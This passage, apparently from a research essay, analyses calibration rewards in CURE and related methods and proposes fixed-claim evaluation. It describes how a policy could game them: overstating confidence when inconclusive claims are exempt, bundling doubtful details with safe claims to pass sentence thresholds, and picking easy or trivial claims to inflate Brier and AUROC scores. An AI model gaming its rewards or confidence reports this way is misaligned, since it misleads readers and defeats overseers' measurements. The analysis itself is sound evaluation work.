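| Half credit | 65% | slightly overconfident |
| Count as false | 40% | badly overconfident |

The spread is even wider for Song and colleagues' 320 hand-checked claims. A model that assigned every claim the same confidence would look well calibrated at 95% if inconclusive claims were left out, and at 55% if they were counted as false.

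If inconclusive claims are exempt, the policy can state 99% confidence in the fern sale without risking a penalty, and readers will believe the number. If they count as false, the policy is rewarded for stating the chance that a search will confirm the claim, which for an obscure truth may be far below the chance that it is true. CURE compromises by setting the confidence target for these claims at 0.5, but any claim at 0.5 falls below the cutoff of 0.8 and is dropped. Its accuracy reward has only two values, so an inconclusive claim presumably loses 0.6, as a false one does.

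Calibration-aware generation counts an inconclusive claim as unsupported when it scores a sentence, but a sentence only has to pass a threshold to count as reliable, so the claim's effect depends on the other claims in the sentence. The best thresholds were around 0.4 to 0.5. "Ilse Brandvoort, a botanist from Haarlem, sold 212 pressed ferns" might contain two supported claims and one inconclusive one, the fern sale. It would score 0.67 and count as reliable, and GPT-5 is instructed to treat a reliable sentence as fully correct. In a sentence of its own, the fern sale would score 0. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could exploit this by putting doubtful details in the same sentence as safe ones. Training it to imitate a fixed set of examples gives it no such incentive, although it may pick up the habit from the examples.

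CURE's verifiability check is meant to remove statements that could never get a verdict. It rejects undefined references such as "the war" and most value judgements. But its prompt accepts the claim that the price of gold "could drop" if demand for jewellery disappeared, on the grounds that the condition makes the claim possible to assess. A model that wrote "If she traded abroad, she could have sold ferns in Ghent" might pass the same check.

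### Raising calibration with easy claims

A policy that chooses its own claims can improve its calibration score without getting better at telling which of its claims are true. If 60% of its claims are true and it states 60% confidence in each, its Brier score is 0.24. If it switches to easier claims, 90% of which are true, and states 90% confidence in each, its score improves to 0.09, even though it still gives true and false claims the same confidence.

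*Think Through Uncertainty* saw something close to this when it trained accuracy and confidence together, with a reward for each claim of

> z + 1 − (z − p)² − 0.6

where p is the stated confidence. For a policy that reports its true chance q of being right, this works out at q² + 0.4 on average. The fern sale, at 30%, would earn 0.49. A truism at 95% would earn 1.30. The Brier term rewards honesty about any given claim, but it also adds to the advantage of the easy one. In the joint runs, about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9, and the calibration part of the reward rose and fell with the accuracy part. AUROC reached at most 0.621 on FactBench, compared with 0.667 when CURE trained the two separately.

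Separate training removes this incentive from the confidence stage but not from the accuracy stage, where every correct claim earns 0.4, whether it is hard or trivial. "Ilse Brandvoort was a person" is specific and objective enough to pass the verifiability check, so the relevance judge is the main obstacle to padding. Trivial claims can also inflate AUROC. A model that mixed truisms at 0.99 confidence with wild guesses at 0.1 would rank its claims almost perfectly, even if its confidence scores did not separate true from false among the claims in between.

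A fairer test would not let the model choose the claims. Evaluators could collect a fixed set of claims with known answers, some famous and some obscure, and ask the model for its confidence in each one before and after training. Any improvement could not then come from the model choosing easier claims. For people like Ilse Brandvoort, evaluators would first have to find claims that can be verified, perhaps by using the archives in Haarlem instead of a search engine.
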